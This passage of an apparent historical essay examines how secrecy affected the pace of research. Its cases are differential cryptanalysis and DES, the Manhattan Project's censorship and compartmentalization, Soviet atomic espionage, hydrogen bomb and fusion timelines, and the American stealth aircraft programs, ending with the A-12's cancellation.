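The case is mixed evidence for Kantrowitz's view that secret programs miss what open ones find. A handful of people at GCHQ had the main ideas first, but they missed digital signatures and a family of methods based on the "knapsack problem", a mathematical puzzle about filling a bag with items of different sizes. Ellis notes that the knapsack methods turned out to be weak.

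### Differential cryptanalysis

The second discovery was a way of attacking ciphers, and its secret discoverers made much better use of it. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. IBM designed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the US government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES scrambles a block of 64 bits (ones and zeros) in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round uses eight tables, known as S-boxes, to replace groups of six bits with groups of four.

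In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For two inputs *a* and *b* and the same key *k*,

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing the key. Some input differences are especially likely to produce a particular output difference. For one S-box in DES, a certain input difference gives the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when an even spread would give 2. By following the likeliest differences from round to round over a great many pairs, the attacker can eventually work out the key.

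*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that IBM's team had known about this attack by 1974 and had designed the cipher to resist it. The team ensured that no input difference could lead to the same output difference in more than 8 of 32 pairs, a chance of one in four. It also arranged the cipher so that any useful trail of differences would pass through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. An attacker would have to follow the trail for at least 12 rounds, and so through at least about 19 S-boxes. If each S-box acts independently, the chance that a pair of messages follows the whole trail is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about one in 270 billion.

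The public learned of the attack in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a simple version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, when he broke a stronger version of FEAL. That July, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) showed that the attack could break a version of DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every possible key. The full 16-round DES was much harder to break. Biham and Shamir later estimated that an attacker would need the target to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages.

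The secret researchers were therefore about 16 years ahead, a much longer lead than in public-key cryptography. Coppersmith helped design DES and had an interest in defending it, but his account is credible because the S-boxes had been public since the 1970s and outsiders had already worked out several of his design rules by studying them. Few academics worked on ciphers before the late 1970s, which may help explain the long gap. Neither case shows how far ahead secret cryptographers usually are, because agencies may never have disclosed some of their discoveries, and open researchers may have made other discoveries first.

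IBM and the NSA used their knowledge of the attack to protect everyone who relied on DES, including banks and their customers, without explaining how. Coppersmith writes that IBM kept its design rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the American advantage over other countries in cryptography. Secrecy was a sensible way to keep that lead, at least if rivals hadn't found the attack themselves, which nobody outside their agencies could know. But it left other designers without knowledge they needed to make their ciphers secure. NTT's engineers probably didn't know about the attack when they designed FEAL, and anyone who used its early versions had a cipher that the NSA may have been able to break for years.

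Because IBM would not explain how it had chosen the S-boxes in DES, many people also suspected that the S-boxes contained a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read the messages. Coppersmith published the rules 17 years after DES became a standard, partly to answer this suspicion.

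## Nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, and people who believe secret projects can move fast usually cite it first. A few physicists began the secrecy more than two years before the Army took over the work.

### The physicists' own censorship

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone split uranium. He persuaded the British government to keep his chain reaction patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought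 his chain reaction would never work and found scientific secrecy alien, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

Szilard tried again in New York in early 1939, after German chemists had split uranium. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work.

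In March 1939, groups in New York and Paris found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the plan but went along with the majority, and two prominent British physicists promised support.

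Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 history of the bomb, attributes the refusal to an American letter that had already appeared in a journal. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. His group also needed to publish first to get money for nuclear power, and it had seen a news report that wrongly credited Americans with its own discovery.

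On April 22, 1939, the French published their estimate that each split nucleus releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which started official research. Publication clearly sped up research in both countries, though perhaps not by much. Georgy Flerov and a colleague in Leningrad, who were not part of Szilard's plan, had made a similar estimate that same month.

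When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The US government's uranium committee did almost nothing about this, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own calculations for a reactor, a machine that runs a controlled chain reaction. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a finished thesis, and Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element, plutonium, that could also be split. Szilard also wanted to pay extra to young physicists who agreed not to publish, because they had not yet made their names.

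In June 1940 an American journal published an experiment by two physicists that showed the first step in making plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them. His committee released the harmless papers and passed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

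### Did a withheld measurement mislead Germany?

The most consequential secret may have been the American finding that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. When Fermi measured graphite's absorption in 1940, Szilard asked him not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, their superior at Columbia, eventually sided with Szilard.

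In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite at more than twice Fermi's value, probably because of impurities in the graphite. German researchers turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, and never had enough of it. Quist thinks the error set German research back considerably, but Weart writes only that publishing Fermi's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

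Two of Joliot's colleagues, who had escaped to Britain, made the same mistake as Bothe. They were on the Allied side, so someone could check their result against Fermi's, while Bothe had nothing to check his against. This comparison is good evidence that secrecy kept a German error from being corrected.

The episode is weaker evidence that Bothe's error kept Germany from building a reactor. In 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out that impurities in the graphite could explain Bothe's result. Army officials apparently concluded that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much, and that heavy water from occupied Norway was a better choice. Fermi's figure might have convinced them that graphite was worth the expense. But a reactor was still a long way from a bomb, and in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Secrecy probably delayed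 German reactor research, but one bad measurement is far from enough to show that it prevented a German bomb.

### The silence that Flerov noticed

The censorship was also a clue that bomb work was under way. In early 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had published in 1940. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

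Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941. Quist dates the start of the Soviet bomb project to February 1943. Still, Flerov had correctly inferred a secret program from the contents of journals alone, so Breit's committee had protected the results of American research without hiding its importance.

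American censors later took more care to avoid conspicuous silence. When the Army cleared people off a large area of Washington State to build a plutonium factory at Hanford, the censors let local newspapers report the removals because they thought complete silence would attract more attention.

### Groves and compartmentalization

After the Army took charge in 1942, General Groves compartmentalized nearly everything. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes the rules. Employees worked in small teams and could not discuss or inspect another team's work. Officials divided up factory blueprints so that few people could tell what a plant was for. The Chicago laboratory, which worked on reactors, exchanged information with Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, under a written agreement that named who could take part and which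 subjects they had to avoid. In *Loose Talk*, Shapin (2021) reports the historian Alex Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew it was building an atomic weapon.

Groves argued that compartmentalization made the project faster as well as safer, because it made scientists "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. Many of the scientists disagreed. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, comparing the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". The physicist James Franck conceded after the war that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said it had wasted talent and "precious time".

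Szilard told a congressional committee that compartmentalization had kept the scientists from realizing that they could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in one type of bomb. Without compartmentalization, he said, "we could have had it eighteen months earlier".

Szilard was probably describing 1940 and 1941, before Groves arrived. In the spring of 1940, the Birmingham physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need little enough uranium-235 to be practical. The American leadership accepted this only about 18 months later, in the autumn of 1941. Britain had sent its reports to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, who locked them in a safe. Mark Oliphant, whose group had developed the magnetron, discovered this when he visited in August 1941, and he told other American physicists about the British findings himself.

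This is the best-documented long delay in the American project, and secrecy was one of its causes. Briggs was also a slow and cautious manager, and his committee had achieved little even before the British reports arrived. A more energetic chairman could have shown them to the right people without publishing anything. The episode is therefore a good argument against keeping information from one's own experts, but we can learn little from it about the effects of Groves's later rules.

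Neither Groves nor Szilard was neutral. Groves was defending his own policy. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled a warning that Szilard would cause trouble because he wanted scientists to run the project.

Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists' work was crucial but was only one of many things the project needed. The factories that made uranium-235 and plutonium took more than four-fifths of the money, and Los Alamos took about 4%. Los Alamos tested its first bomb in July 1945, soon after it had enough plutonium. Restrictions that only slowed down the physicists might not have delayed the bomb, because without them the physicists would have finished early and then waited for the factories. To delay the bomb, compartmentalization would probably have had to hold up the factories.

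At least one episode suggests that classification slowed the work. The Navy was developing its own way to enrich uranium, or increase its share of uranium-235. Groves's advisers had rejected this method because it could not do all the enrichment. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, realized that it could do the first part and supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. Groves had a factory built in about three months. He later agreed with Oppenheimer that they had blundered in not seeing this earlier, and thought a larger plant started sooner would have appreciably raised production in the summer of 1945.

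Groves's advisers already knew the Navy's method existed, so secrecy wasn't the only reason they missed its value. But Navy and Army researchers had largely stopped exchanging results, and more contact might have led someone to combine the methods earlier. The delay to the first uranium bomb was probably weeks or months, not the 18 months Szilard claimed.

Groves also relaxed security when he thought it would slow the project down. Security officers did not want to clear Oppenheimer, who had many communist friends and relatives, but Groves overruled them because he considered Oppenheimer essential. He told his staff to telephone him directly if anything threatened to delay the bomb by even a day.

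Secrecy probably helped the project most by keeping politicians away from it. Officials feared that Congress would see the bomb as a waste of money, so until 1944 they paid for it out of general Army funds. In February 1944, they needed at least $600 million for the next year and told three leaders of the House of Representatives, who got the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues. When Congressman Albert Engel threatened to oppose the spending a year later, officials promised him a tour. Some theories of secrecy predict this protection from interference, but Congress might well have paid for the bomb in wartime if it had known about it. Compartmentalization kept workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plants from learning about a danger in the material they handled.

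### Why Los Alamos had an open colloquium

Los Alamos had looser rules on sharing information than the rest of the project. In 1942 the physicists studying how a bomb would work were scattered among at least eight universities and institutes. John Manley, who coordinated their experiments, spent the summer traveling between them. He and Oppenheimer were among those who recommended putting everyone in one place. The site they chose was remote and fenced, and Army censors read the mail. These controls made leaks less likely, so the laboratory could let its scientists talk more freely with each other.

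Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, describe how the scientists used this freedom. In May 1943 the physicist Hans Bethe proposed a regular colloquium for the whole staff. At the first one Oppenheimer reviewed the entire program, which disturbed Groves. The two men compromised by admitting only people who had science degrees and had been vouched for, and by restricting talk about work at other sites. The admission rule excluded most technicians and most of the enlisted men in the laboratory.

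Oppenheimer defended the colloquium on grounds of effectiveness, morale and security. Scientists who knew the whole problem might suggest solutions outside their own specialty. Edward Teller, who organized the meetings, argued that restrictions would defeat this purpose. Groves came to accept the colloquium, but said it existed mainly for morale. Some scientists partly agreed with him. Victor Weisskopf said of a similar council that it was important to feel that one knew what was going on, even if this was an illusion.

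The change from scattered groups to an open laboratory doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the staff, budget and equipment all grew at the same time. The testimony that Thorpe and Shapin collected is mostly about morale and Oppenheimer's leadership, and nobody in it estimates the time saved. The managers' choices are the strongest evidence. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher threatened to stay away if Los Alamos became a military laboratory, partly because they thought military ranks would keep scientists from criticizing their superiors. Groves, who cared about speed above all, gave in to them and then tolerated the colloquium too.

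### What the spies gave the Soviet Union

The openness inside Los Alamos also helped spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. At least two others at the laboratory also passed on information. Groves's security forces tapped telephones and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015). They did find Soviet contacts at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories and removed the employees involved. In 1944 the project's internal history recorded that quick action had prevented any substantial leak, according to *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014).

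The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, closely modeled on the American one, in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test. Groves had suggested in 1945 that a foreign bomb would be a problem for Americans' grandchildren, while many scientists had predicted that one would take about five years.

In 1951 a congressional committee estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet project, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the spies by 1951 or 1952, which implies a saving of roughly one and a half to three years. Both figures are informed guesses about what would have happened without espionage.

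Having a design did not by itself let the Soviet Union build a bomb quickly. It had the plutonium bomb's design for four years before its test, and spent most of that time finding uranium and building factories. Its first reactor for making plutonium started up only in June 1948. By one Soviet account, uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany in 1945 saved about a year, nearly as much as the lower estimates of the time saved by espionage. Soviet engineers also had to redo much of the work. As Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) relate in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, the historian Michael Gordin found that Soviet solder, washers and other basic materials differed from American ones, so engineers had to measure their properties even when they had the full American details.

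If Holloway is right, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the American lead from about four years to six or seven. The secrecy the United States actually achieved may have added very little to its lead, because by 1949 the Soviet Union was limited mainly by its plutonium supply.

### Five hydrogen bombs

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of how long a secret lasts because five countries developed one. It gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the first atomic bombs. American scientists found a workable design in early 1951. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946 and was in prison by 1951, so he could not have passed on the design.

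| Country | First atomic bomb test | First hydrogen bomb test | Time between the two | Time after the US hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14 years 7 months |
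| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 9 months |

The Soviet date is for the first test of a full hydrogen bomb. A Soviet bomb tested in August 1953 used some fusion fuel but had a more limited design.

The Defense Science Board wrote that secrecy had not "long delayed" hydrogen bombs in Britain or China. This is fair for Britain, whose government decided to build the weapon in July 1954 and tested it three years and four months later. The United States had taken two years and nine months from President Truman's decision. China's test came almost 15 years after the American one, but China had no atomic bomb until 1964 and then went from atomic to hydrogen bomb faster than any other country. In both Britain and China, the date of the first hydrogen bomb test seems to have depended mostly on when the government made a serious effort.

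France is the best evidence that keeping the hydrogen bomb's design secret had some value. It had money and good physicists, but needed eight and a half years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Some French participants recalled that in 1967 a British official told them which of their ideas was the right one. If so, they did not settle on the central idea until about 16 years after Americans discovered it. But France had given the hydrogen bomb a low priority until the mid-1960s, so its scientists had not been searching hard that whole time.

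Among countries that were trying, the secret lasted about three to five years, and perhaps longer in France. These figures overstate how long the idea stayed secret, because a country that has the idea still needs time to build and test a bomb. They also reflect the fact that everyone knew after 1952 that a hydrogen bomb was possible, so each later country could spend money on the problem with some confidence that a solution existed.

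Secrecy may also have slowed the American hydrogen bomb. Until 1949 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission considered the idea too secret to discuss even with its own military liaison committee, so the armed forces did not ask for the weapon. *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021) reports that Teller thought secrecy hindered weapons development. But the main obstacle was technical, because the design scientists had pursued since the war turned out not to work.

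### Finding out what was really secret

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, Smyth's history of the bomb project. Groves and his advisers had allowed Smyth to include facts that were already widely known, that others could easily work out, or that did not matter for building a bomb. The report had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Many of the project's physicists first learned from it what other laboratories had done.

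Soviet scientists carefully read a Russian translation of the Smyth Report. They learned from it which methods of making bomb material had worked, which saved them from some dead ends. But the report explained physics and administration much more fully than chemistry, metallurgy or engineering. Wellerstein argues that this focus protected the technical secrets the US government valued most. This is consistent with the Soviet experience, since engineering took the most time.

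The first version of the report mentioned that byproducts in a reactor could absorb neutrons and interfere with the chain reaction. American officials removed the passage from the commercial edition, but the Soviet translators compared the two versions and put it back, learning from an American omission as Flerov had in the library.

To test how much protection secrecy provided, the government's Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists in the 1960s to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They had no experience of weapons work. They took less than three years, and the laboratory's experts judged that their design would probably have worked. The physicists did not have to make plutonium or build anything, so the experiment tested only the secrecy of the design, which by then evidently provided little protection.

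The best-known public test of nuclear secrecy came in 1979, when Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, explaining how he thought hydrogen bombs worked. He had used public documents and interviews and had never held a clearance. The government sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act made the information secret from the moment it was created, and in March a judge blocked publication. During the lawsuit, a researcher found sensitive reports in the public section of the Los Alamos library that officials had declassified by mistake. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

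The lawsuit confirmed that the article was worth reading. Harris describes this as a general problem with nuclear secrecy since the 1970s, with attempts to hide information drawing attention to it. Morland's success also suggests that a determined outsider could reconstruct the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb after a quarter of a century. No country is known to have built one with the help of his article, but this is weak evidence that publication was harmless, because a country needs an atomic bomb first, and most of the few that had one already had the hydrogen bomb too.

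### What changed when the secrecy ended

By the end of 1945, reviewers working under the Tolman Committee's policy had released about 500 Manhattan Project documents. Most research on reactors and fusion stayed secret for another decade or more. If secrecy had been holding these fields back, they should have sped up once it ended.

Research on civil nuclear reactors "accelerated remarkably" after governments released much of their reactor research for the 1955 Geneva conference, according to the Defense Science Board. Scientists at the conference compared basic measurements that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had each made in secret, and the numbers agreed closely. The four countries had done the same work, and their secrecy had not kept the results from one another.

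The board did not separate the effects of the release from those of other changes. Until Congress changed the law in 1954, private companies could not own reactors, however much they knew about them. The government also began to subsidize power stations. Several of the first reactors to generate electricity for the public came out of secret programs. The Soviet Union connected one to the grid in 1954, Britain opened a station in 1956 that also made plutonium for weapons, and the first large American station, in 1957, used technology from the Navy's submarines. Secrecy does not seem to have prevented governments from building the first power reactors, but it would have made it very hard for an international industry to build the next hundred.

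Controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power from fusion, is a more useful case because funding and ownership changed less. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began secret programs around 1950. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, surprised British scientists by describing Soviet fusion experiments in a public lecture. All three countries released most of their research at a second Geneva conference in 1958. They had tried many of the same approaches, and in all three countries the hot gas kept escaping from the magnetic fields meant to hold it.

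Despite the openness, progress on this problem was disappointing for most of the next ten years, which suggests that the physics had been a bigger obstacle than the secrecy.

The benefit came in 1968, when Soviet scientists announced that a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak had held much hotter gas than any rival. Western researchers doubted the measurements, so a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them in 1969. Within about a year, Princeton University had converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak, and laboratories around the world followed. The British could not have made this visit under the old secrecy rules. Without it, American scientists might have kept working on less promising machines for years, although they could eventually have learned about the tokamak from spies or their own experiments.

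Soviet physicists first proposed the tokamak in the early 1950s despite working in secret. Open exchange later let other people check the idea and adopt it.

Inertial fusion, in which lasers or other beams crush a tiny pellet of fuel, stayed secret longer because it is closer to weapons physics. Scientists at Livermore began studying it around 1960 and published the general idea in 1972. In one approach, the lasers heat a small container around the pellet instead of the pellet itself. The government kept much of the work on this approach classified until December 1993. By then, researchers in Japan and Germany had been publishing on it for years, while American scientists with clearances could not discuss it freely with them.

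In December 2022 Livermore's National Ignition Facility used this approach to get 3.15 megajoules of energy out of a fuel pellet, more than the 2.05 its lasers had delivered. That was 29 years after the declassification, so the release did not produce a rapid breakthrough. The experiment needed a far more powerful laser than anyone had in 1993. The government funded that laser largely to study weapons without testing them, so the field's military connection was a reason for both its secrecy and the funding of its main machine. Declassification let university and foreign scientists join the work and criticize it, but nobody has measured how much time this saved.

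## Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft reflects so little of a radar's signal back to the radar that it can get close before anyone detects it. Engineers call the strength of this reflection the aircraft's radar cross-section. The signal weakens as it spreads out on its way to the aircraft, and the echo weakens again on its way back. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft therefore depends on the fourth root of the cross-section:

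*detection distance* = *constant* × (*cross-section*)^(1/4)

Suppose a radar can detect an ordinary bomber 200 miles away. If designers cut the bomber's radar cross-section to a tenth, the radar will still detect it at about 112 miles. To bring the distance down to 20 miles, they must cut the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. The American stealth program had this goal in the 1970s, according to *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

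Coatings can absorb some of the radar signal, but the aircraft's shape matters more. A flat panel tilted away from the radar acts like a mirror, reflecting most of the signal in another direction.

### A Soviet theory in American hands

Even a well-tilted panel has edges, which scatter radar waves in many directions. An older theory, physical optics, ignored the unusual electric currents that a radar wave sets up near an edge. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev found a way to calculate these currents and the waves they give off, as IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* explains. Before building a shape, engineers could then predict much more accurately how strongly it would reflect radar.

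Ufimtsev worked at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute but published his theory openly. Ufimtsev (2018) dates the theory's name to a talk at a Soviet symposium in 1962, the year he published *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962). The US Air Force, which routinely translated Soviet technical literature, produced an unclassified English version of the book in 1971.

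The American companies Lockheed and Northrop both used the theory. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secretive development division, the Skunk Works, called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology". A Northrop engineer quotes this remark in a text hosted by Monash University, and recalls singing "Go Ufimtsev" with a co-worker to the tune of a college football song. Westwick writes that Northrop's team was especially quick to see the theory's importance, but Lockheed won the first contract, so the theory alone did not decide who built the better aircraft.

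The theory's author worked for the Soviet Defense Ministry, so the Soviet Union could have used the theory first. Publishing the book gave the idea to the Americans, but Soviet designers could still use it, so openness can't explain why they didn't build a stealth aircraft.

Different priorities are a more likely explanation. Soviet-made air defenses had destroyed many American-made aircraft in Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, so the United States urgently needed a way past them. The Soviet Union had less reason to look for one because the defenses were its own. It was also behind in computers, which designers needed to calculate radar reflections and pilots needed to keep such oddly shaped aircraft stable. There is little direct evidence about what Soviet officials thought. *Pytor Ufimtsev*, a page on a personal website, describes the theory as "all but ignored" in the Soviet Union,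 which weakly supports this explanation.

Soviet openness probably helped the United States. Keeping Ufimtsev's book secret might not have delayed the Americans for long, though, because the Air Force had been funding research on radar reflection at the universities of Michigan and Ohio State since the 1950s. Ufimtsev also read unclassified American papers on the subject, so American openness had helped Soviet research too.

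### From Have Blue to the F-117

The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, started the stealth program in 1974. Lockheed beat Northrop in a contest to build a small prototype, Have Blue, and then developed it into an attack aircraft, the F-117.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | The program begins at the lowest level of classification, Confidential |
| 1976 | Lockheed wins the prototype contract, and the Pentagon turns the work into a special access program |
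| December 1977 | Have Blue flies, 20 months after the contract |
| August 1980 | The Pentagon announces that it is working on stealth |
| June 1981 | The F-117 flies, 31 months after its own contract |
| October 1983 | The F-117 enters service |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon admits that the F-117 exists |
| January 1991 | F-117s attack Baghdad on the first night of the Gulf War, their first major combat |

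Westwick attributes this speed partly to secrecy. Few auditors and procurement officers oversaw the Skunk Works. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the program, so they could not question its budget or call its managers to hearings. Secrecy also protected the small stealth teams from their own companies' bureaucracy. We would expect these benefits if secrecy works as political cover.

Strict secrecy can't explain the invention of stealth aircraft. Lockheed and Northrop designed their competing aircraft in 1975 and early 1976, when the program was only Confidential, and Lockheed already had the winning design by the time the Pentagon imposed special access. The stricter rules may have helped Lockheed build the aircraft quickly.

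An open project of the same period was about as fast. General Dynamics flew the YF-16, the prototype of the F-16 fighter, in early 1974, about 22 months after it received the contract. The Air Force had announced the program publicly but deliberately limited its paperwork. The comparison is rough because the YF-16 did not need to evade radar, but it shows that a government can relax its oversight of a small team without hiding the project.

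Secrecy did not make every stealth aircraft quick to build. Northrop won the contract for the B-2 bomber in 1981 under similar restrictions, and the aircraft first flew in July 1989. It was much larger and more complicated than the F-117, which accounts for some of the difference. The program also had more oversight, and Northrop's engineers complained that government auditors distracted them from technical problems.

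Security rules slowed the B-2 as well. They restricted the close contact between designers and the workers who made the parts, which both companies otherwise relied on. New employees could wait weeks or months for a clearance, paid but unable to work on stealth. Westwick estimates that security added about 15% to the bomber's cost, not counting the harm from workers being unable to share information.

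Competition between Lockheed and Northrop probably helped more than secrecy did. John Cashen, a Northrop designer, joked that his enemy was Lockheed's Skunk Works, not the Soviet Union. The companies also found different solutions. Lockheed put its radar specialists in charge and built the F-117 from flat panels, while Northrop gave more say to aerodynamics specialists, who preferred curves. Northrop's approach hurt it in the first contest but helped it design the B-2, which had to fly much farther.

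DARPA and the Air Force kept the Lockheed and Northrop teams apart, with one important exception. Lockheed had proposed a flying wing, which has no separate body or tail, for a surveillance aircraft. DARPA's managers gave that job to Northrop but liked Lockheed's idea and hinted that Northrop should consider it. Northrop chose another shape for the surveillance aircraft but later used the flying wing for the B-2. Northrop might not have considered the flying wing if the managers had strictly enforced the separation.

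Long-term funding also mattered. The 20 months for Have Blue do not include two decades of earlier research on radar reflection, much of it unclassified. Northrop had started its own radar physics group in the early 1960s. Lockheed also used parts from existing aircraft, including the F-16's flight controls.

Even inside the Skunk Works, some managers judged the project too risky and refused to pay for a key experiment. A manager in Lockheed's ordinary aircraft division, outside the secret organization, found the money. If fewer people at the company had known about the idea, Lockheed might have abandoned it.

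Secrecy therefore most plausibly helped the F-117 get built quickly by keeping Congress and the auditors away. A later Navy stealth aircraft had the same protection, but the results were very different.

### The A-12 and the knowledge it lacked

In 1984 the Pentagon ordered the Navy to develop the A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft that could fly from carriers. It was a special access program from the beginning. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the main contract in January 1988, beating a team led by Northrop. They agreed to build eight test aircraft, to fly the first in June 1990, and to pay any costs above a ceiling of about $4.8 billion.

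The Navy canceled the A-12 contract on January 7, 1991, before any of the aircraft had flown. The A-12 was at least $1 billion over budget, 8,000 pounds overweight and 18 months late, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). The magazine lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, alongside protective Navy officials, timid Pentagon staff and overoptimistic contractors.

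The contractors blamed the government for withholding what the Air Force had learned from the F-117 and B-2. They said this knowledge covered composite materials, engines, electronics and weight estimation, and that without it they had to repeat expensive work. In their lawsuit, *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. United States* (1996), Judge Hodges wrote that the companies "had reason to expect" access to the two programs. The government eventually granted access, but the contractors said it came too late to help.

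The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, written for a later stage of the case, answers that the contract did not promise information from other special access programs, and that the companies had assured the Navy they and their subcontractors had "real world experience" of stealth. General Dynamics had hired Lockheed as a subcontractor because it considered Lockheed's support critical. But Lockheed's engineers would have needed the Air Force's permission to share what they knew from the F-117.

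The brief also says that before awarding the contract, the Navy warned the contractors that their design would probably weigh thousands of pounds more than they expected. They rejected the Navy's calculation and, largely for business reasons, put off a more accurate estimate until they had won. This weakens their complaint about weight in particular, since the Navy had told them roughly what a better method would have shown.

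They also bid 7.5% less than they expected the work to cost, hoping to win later orders for hundreds of aircraft. Northrop's bid was $563 million higher. The Navy attributed most of the difference to business factors such as assumptions about inflation, though Northrop may also have asked for more because it knew from the B-2 how hard stealth was.

No court decided whether the missing knowledge had caused the failure, because the evidence was secret. The government's lawyers received some of it while the government was refusing to let General Dynamics share it with the company's own lawyers. In one interview under oath, a former Navy official mistakenly revealed secrets to lawyers who had no clearance for them. Copies of the transcript circulated, and a lawyer read parts of it aloud in court before the government noticed. After a similar mistake by an admiral, Hodges stopped the exchange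 of evidence. He allowed it to resume for a year, then ended it permanently in 1995.

The courts could still rule on the schedule, and Hodges (2007), in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation and General Dynamics Corporation v. United States of America*, upheld the cancellation because the Navy could reasonably conclude that the companies would not deliver on time. By then the companies had spent $3.88 billion and the government had paid them $2.68 billion, as Courthouse News reports. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that neither side could pursue its claims for more money because a fair trial would risk revealing state secrets. Justice Antonin Scalia called the result "rough, very rough, equity", according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Dispenses 'Rough Equity' in Ruling on State Secrets*.

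The case is good evidence that secrecy kept useful knowledge from the contractors for a time. It is much less certain that earlier access would have saved the aircraft. The companies lacked experience with the composite materials, but they had also planned to go from design to assembly in nine months, when such work normally took 14. They were competitors on another fighter program, and a Pentagon analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they were unwilling to share technology with each other. Looser classification would not have ended this commercial secrecy.

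### How the A-12's problems stayed hidden

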